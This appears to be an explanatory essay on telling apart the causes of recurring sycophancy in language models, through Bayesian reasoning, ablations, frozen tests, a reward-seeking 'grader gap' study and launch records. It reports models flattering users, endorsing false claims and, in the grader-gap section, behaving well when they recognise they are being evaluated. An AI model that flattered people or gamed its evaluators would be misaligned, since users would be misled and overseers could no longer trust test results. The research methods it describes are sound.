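Sycophancy would probably return under almost any of the explanations, so a return does little to show which is right. As an invented example, suppose that each return has one main cause and that the five explanations start out equally likely, at 20% each. Each explanation is then given a chance that a return would appear if it were the main cause. This chance is highest for the approval incentive, which never goes away, and lowest for noise, which would often leave the scores flat. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by this chance and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a further result, in which the developer retrains the model without its newest reward term and the rise disappears.

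| Main cause | Chance of a return | Probability after a return | Chance that removing the term removes the rise | Probability after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval incentive | 0.9 | 26% | 0.3 | 22% |
| Commercial trade-off | 0.8 | 23% | 0.3 | 19% |
| Evaluation priorities | 0.7 | 20% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Reward mix | 0.7 | 20% | 0.9 | 50% |
| Noise | 0.4 | 11% | 0.1 | 3% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The return of sycophancy alone raises the probability of the leading explanation by only 6 points, whereas the retraining result raises that of the reward mix from 20% to 50%. The approval incentive and the commercial trade-off keep a fair share of the probability because the removed term may have been how approval got into training, or managers may have added it to increase use.

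The retraining result is this informative only if the developer also retrains with the term still in place and sees the rise again. Without that control, noise could easily explain the result, because a chance rise tends to vanish on a second attempt. If the chance for noise in the fourth column were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the final probability would be 23% for noise and 40% for the reward mix.

The conclusion also depends on starting beliefs. Someone who initially thought a commercial choice 60% likely and each other explanation 10% likely would still put the commercial choice at 59% after both results. Retraining can show what changed the model, but learning why the company changed the reward takes a different kind of evidence.

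### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval incentive | Sycophancy climbs again under an unchanged reward mix, and more with harder training. It stays lower when training uses no approval signal. | It stays flat through repeated training on approval, or returns just as strongly without it. | Anyone, for open models; the developer, for its own |
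| Commercial trade-off | Before the launch, the people who approved it saw both a sycophancy result and a gain in use, and launched for the gain. | They had no sycophancy result, or they regularly turned down agreeable versions that people used more. | The company, unless a court or regulator obtains the records |
| Evaluation priorities | The new version fails the launch checks that applied to the earlier one. | It passes those checks. | The developer; outsiders only if it publishes the checks |
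| Reward mix | Restoring the old signals and weights removes the rise, in repeated training runs. | The rise survives. | The developer |
| Noise | The rise vanishes when both versions take the same test again. | The rise persists with new prompts, repeated samples and a second grader. | Anyone who can still use both versions |

### A frozen test for every version

Noise is the easiest explanation to check, and the other tests make little sense until someone has ruled it out. The tester writes a set of prompts before the next version exists, keeps them private because published prompts can end up in training data, and runs every version on them with the same grader, system prompt and settings. The tester should also rerun the old version alongside the new one, several times per prompt, instead of relying on its archived score.

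Yao and colleagues offer a good pattern for the factual part of such a test. They make every suggestion twice, once naming a wrong answer and once the right one. A model that moves equally readily towards either suggestion is following the speaker, while one that moves only towards right answers may be using the hint to correct itself. The researchers use the same wrong answer for every model and rotate the order of the options so that the right answer appears equally often under each letter. They read the model's choice from its probabilities. This choice matched the letter the model wrote at least 98.5% of the time, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter.

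Multiple-choice questions can't detect flattery, so the set also needs weak poems, doubtful business plans and personal quarrels, and people should grade a sample of the replies. It should also measure coldness to catch over-correction. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% needs about 1,050 independent prompts per version.

A frozen set becomes outdated, however, because the questions on which a model gives in depend on how it was trained, as Huang and Cai found. Testers can address this by drawing a fresh set in the same way at each release and running it on both the old and new versions. If sycophancy rises on the fresh set but not the frozen one, either the model now gives in on different questions or the developer has trained it on something close to the frozen prompts.

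The same approach tests evaluation priorities without retraining. The developer applies last year's launch checks, with the same graders and pass marks, to this year's model. If the model fails, the old checks would have blocked its launch.

### Removing one reward term at a time

To ablate the reward mix, the developer starts from the checkpoint that the sycophantic version started from and repeats its training with the same data, leaving out one new reward term. Two new terms require four mixes: neither term, each alone, and both. The developer trains on each mix several times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

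Training each recipe with several random seeds is expensive but hard to do without. Running more prompts makes the score of one trained model more precise, but doesn't show how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. Suppose that three runs with a new term give sycophancy rates of 9%, 12% and 15%, and three runs without it give 5%, 8% and 11%. The averages differ by 4 points, which is only about 1.6 standard errors. A developer who trained just one model of each kind might have compared 15% with 5% and concluded that the term increased sycophancy, or compared 9% with 11% and concluded that it slightly reduced it. With this much variation between runs, reliably detecting a 4-point effect would take about nine runs of each kind. That is feasible with a small model but probably not with a company's largest.

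Removing a term from the reward can also change the optimisation pressure. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, halving every reward has exactly the same effect as halving that pressure. A mix with one term missing may therefore produce less sycophancy simply because the pressure is weaker. One way to control for this is to scale up the remaining terms until the replies' total scores vary as widely as before, then report the results with and without the scaling.

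Outsiders can run ablations like this on open models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) did so with SmolLM3-3B. Its reward was based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that favours answers that are more common than people expect, and combined three terms, for information, prediction and correctness. With the information term alone, the sycophancy score rose by 0.24 under the default prompt and fell by 0.24 under a prompt that described the reward. Accuracy fell by at least 0.25 under both prompts. With the prediction term added, sycophancy fell by about 0.19 under both prompts and accuracy rose.

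So the effect of a term can depend on the other terms used with it and on the prompt used to test the model. The fall of 0.24 also didn't reflect better answers. A model that gives the same answer whether or not a user has stated an opinion scores well on sycophancy, even if that answer is poor. Any ablation should therefore report accuracy next to the sycophancy score.

### How OpenAI traced a different habit to its reward

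Scoring replies on each reward signal separately takes less compute than retraining. OpenAI published no such check for the April 2025 update, but it did one a year later for a less serious problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose further with GPT-5.4.

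The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as everywhere else. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

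The same audit would work for sycophancy. A developer could collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, one candid and one flattering, and score both with every reward signal. This would need more care than a word search, because a flattering reply may also differ from a candid one in length, warmth and detail.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

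If sycophancy followed the same course, outsiders would see an announced fix and then a relapse, and might conclude that the diagnosis was wrong or that the company had broken its promise, when the new model had learned the habit before the fix existed. Recognising such a case requires knowing when each model's training started as well as when it launched. OpenAI's evidence about the goblins also falls short of an ablation, because the company removed the signal and filtered the data together and did not report retraining GPT-5.4 with only the signal removed.

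### Holding the reward still

The approval incentive and the reward mix are hard to separate because adding a user-approval signal fits both explanations. A fixed-reward experiment separates them by keeping every signal, weight and grader the same while varying the base model, the example replies, the random seed and the amount of optimisation. If sycophancy keeps returning, a change in the reward mix can't be responsible. Shapira and colleagues complain that earlier evidence rarely separated the effect of the reward from that of the training method, and a fixed reward would help with that too.

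How the rate of sycophancy changes across versions depends on where each round of training starts. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, one round of training with the old reward can take a repaired model from endorsing 5% of false claims back to 12.5%. If each new version continues from the last one, two more rounds raise the rate to 28% and then 51%. If the developer instead returns to the same base model each time and applies the same repair, the rate should be about the same in every version, and a rise would need another cause, such as harder optimisation or a weaker repair.

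The experiment should therefore include both arms, one continuing from the previous version and one starting afresh, each at two or three levels of pressure. If sycophancy rose in the continuing arm, and at higher pressure in the fresh one, that would support the approval incentive as the cause. If it rose only with certain example replies, the data would be the cause. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation in OLMo-3 came from the choice of models that wrote the preference data, which is a reason to expect this result in some training recipes.

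A more demanding version of this test would remove every approval signal from training. Dropping the thumbs ratings is not enough, because approval can also come from side-by-side comparisons, preference models trained on them, AI judges that follow a rubric about supportiveness, and example replies by models that were themselves trained on human ratings. The test would use only rewards that a program can check, with example replies from a base model or from people told to be candid. The five OLMo-3 versions that Huang and Cai tested come close to this, since they went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Many base models already defer to users, so the right comparison is the base model's own rate of sycophancy, not zero. If sycophancy still rose above that rate, approval could not be the whole cause.

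Even a model trained on approval may flatter people for either of two reasons. It may have picked up a habit from its examples, or it may be responding to what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, measured the second tendency. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is:

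- grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate of the style when the grader opposes it

The gap grew across successive checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, while the models' responsiveness to other authorities stayed fairly flat. To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please.

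For sycophancy, one copy could learn that graders reward agreement while OpenAI's leadership wants candour, and the other could learn the reverse. If the first copy flattered people more, that would support the approval incentive as the cause. If both flattered people equally, a learned habit would be more likely. Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, so it is unknown how well this would work for flattery. They also point out that a model that aims to satisfy its grader may behave well in an evaluation because it recognises that it is being evaluated, which complicates every other test here.

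### Dated launch records

A training experiment cannot show whether a company accepted sycophancy for commercial reasons, because a careless company and a calculating one could produce the same model. The useful evidence is a record of what the people who approved a launch had seen when they approved it. It would list the candidate versions, each one's sycophancy score and effect on usage, the testers' written objections, the passing scores set before the results came in, and who made the decision.

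The most important evidence is the dates on which managers approved a version and received its test results. Suppose a company approves a version on 7 March. If the same managers had received both its sycophancy score and its gain in use by 5 March, they could have traded one against the other. If the company first measured sycophancy on 12 March, after users complained, the managers had no score to consider, although a tester might have warned them in words. Several launches would be more informative than one, because they would show how managers usually chose when the more agreeable candidate also had the better usage figures.

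OpenAI's account of the April 2025 launch gives dates for the rollout and the rollback, but not for the A/B test or the testers' objections, and it doesn't identify who overruled the testers.

### Who can run the tests, and who can demand the records

Researchers outside the companies can run the ablations, the fixed-reward experiment and the approval-free training on open models whose developers publish their data and recipes. The results would show what usually happens but couldn't confirm what happened in ChatGPT. Outsiders can also run a frozen test on commercial models for as long as the old version stays available, though their prompts pass through the company's servers each time. Only the developer has the reward weights, the users' ratings and every discarded candidate.

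The European Union's AI Act requires some of the missing records. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, providers of general-purpose models must document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For models with systemic risk, they must also include evaluation results and, where applicable, describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. If a provider updated this documentation for every release, comparing two editions might reveal a new approval signal. But the annex requires detail only as appropriate to a model's size and risk, and it doesn't explicitly require reward weights or a separate file for each minor update.

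The public can't read these documents either. Providers must supply them on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Article 91* lets it request documentation, and its *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including source code, with fines for refusal. It can use the Article 92 powers only to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. An independent expert with such access could run a frozen test on successive versions, but a moderate rise in flattery would not clearly meet either condition.

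US officials have asked for almost exactly the records needed to tell the explanations apart. In a letter dated 9 December 2025, state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and ten other companies to publicise "the specific, documented changes to training data, fine-tuning, and evaluation frameworks" whenever they detect sycophantic output. They also asked for test results before each rollout, third-party audits, published complaint statistics, and a separation between revenue optimisation and safety decisions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* treats the letter as a warning. The letter gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit themselves, but didn't order them to do anything.

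Courts can compel companies to disclose more, as two copyright disputes show. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give news organisations and authors 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to supply only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In a sycophancy case, a similar sample labelled with dates and model versions would let an expert apply the same grader to every release and check whether ordinary conversations had become more sycophantic. The copyright plaintiffs can't simply share their sample, because a protective order covers it.

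The other ruling, described in Legal Reader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit*, concerned OpenAI's motive for deleting datasets of pirated books. Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce internal communications about the deletion, which it claimed were protected by lawyer-client privilege. She found that OpenAI had made its state of mind an issue by asserting its good faith, so it could not use privilege selectively to block questions about it. If OpenAI defended itself against the states by arguing that it never intended ChatGPT to flatter people, a court might reason the same way about the launch records. But the company could avoid arguing about intent, since consumer protection claims may not depend on it.

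### When two causes are both necessary

The probabilities in the opening calculation added up to 100% because it assumed a single main cause, but shares of blame don't have to. For example, a new reward term might make a model more sycophantic when the launch gate has also stopped checking for sycophancy. The table gives invented rates of sycophancy in the released version.

| | Strong gate | Weak gate |
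|---|---|---|
| Old reward mix | 4% | 4% |
| New reward term | 4% (the gate blocks the new version, so users keep the old one) | 12% |

Removing the new term would have prevented the entire 8-point rise, and so would restoring the gate. Each factor therefore accounts for 100% of the rise, and the two shares add up to 200%. Splitting the blame equally would mislead an engineer, who might expect repairing the gate to remove only half the rise, though it is a reasonable convention if someone has to pay damages.

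The shares can add up to other totals. If the strong gate blocks only the worst versions and the weak gate lets through slightly more sycophancy even under the old mix, the four cells might be 4% and 5% in the top row and 7% and 12% in the bottom row. Restoring the gate then removes 5 of the 8 points and removing the term removes 7, so the shares total 150%. If either cause alone would produce the full increase, both shares are zero.

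This changes how to read the ablation result at the start, which lowered the probability of the evaluation-priorities explanation from 20% to 6% only because the calculation didn't allow two causes at once. Finding that a reward term made the model sycophantic is no evidence that the gate was sound. OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes both a new reward term and a missing test, so evidence for one shouldn't be counted against the other.

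A developer could fill in all four cells with modest resources. It already has the sycophantic version, and the ablation produces the same model without the new term. Running last year's and this year's launch checks on both models would give the four results, though the developer would need extra training runs to account for chance.
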